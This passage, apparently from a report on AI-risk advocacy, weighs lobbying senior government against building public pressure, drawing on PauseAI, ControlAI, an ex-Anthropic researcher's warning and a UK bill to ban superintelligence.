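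Fournes accepts that trying to influence the top of government is more effective when it works. But he argues that the industry has already put far more money and effort into this, which leaves ordinary voters and backbench politicians neglected. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, adds that politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. Wiblin, who writes for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks the public could have more influence than the AI companies, but he says that AI "isn't yet extremely important" to the majorities who want it developed more carefully. He was writing in late November, so even the events of September had not made AI a top priority for them.

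The two approaches already rely on each other. ControlAI asks politicians to sign a statement built around the experts' warning, and PauseAI UK's September protest drew on an estimate from inside Anthropic. Insiders may need campaigners as well. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the risk. PauseAI and ControlAI already had answers, whatever their merits. The CeSIA commenter said that in France, PauseAI publicly challenged Luc Julia, a well-known AI risk sceptic, in a way that would have been difficult for a research centre. Humans in Control, a grassroots group, says that public pressure alone is not enough and that policy work, technical expertise and diplomacy also matter.

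Nobody has measured where a donor's next $100,000 would do more good, and the events of September offer only weak evidence in each direction. Coxon got the world's attention without help from any campaign group, while PauseAI's similar warnings had reached far fewer people over three years. But campaigners had written the only bill before the British Parliament that week to ban superintelligence.
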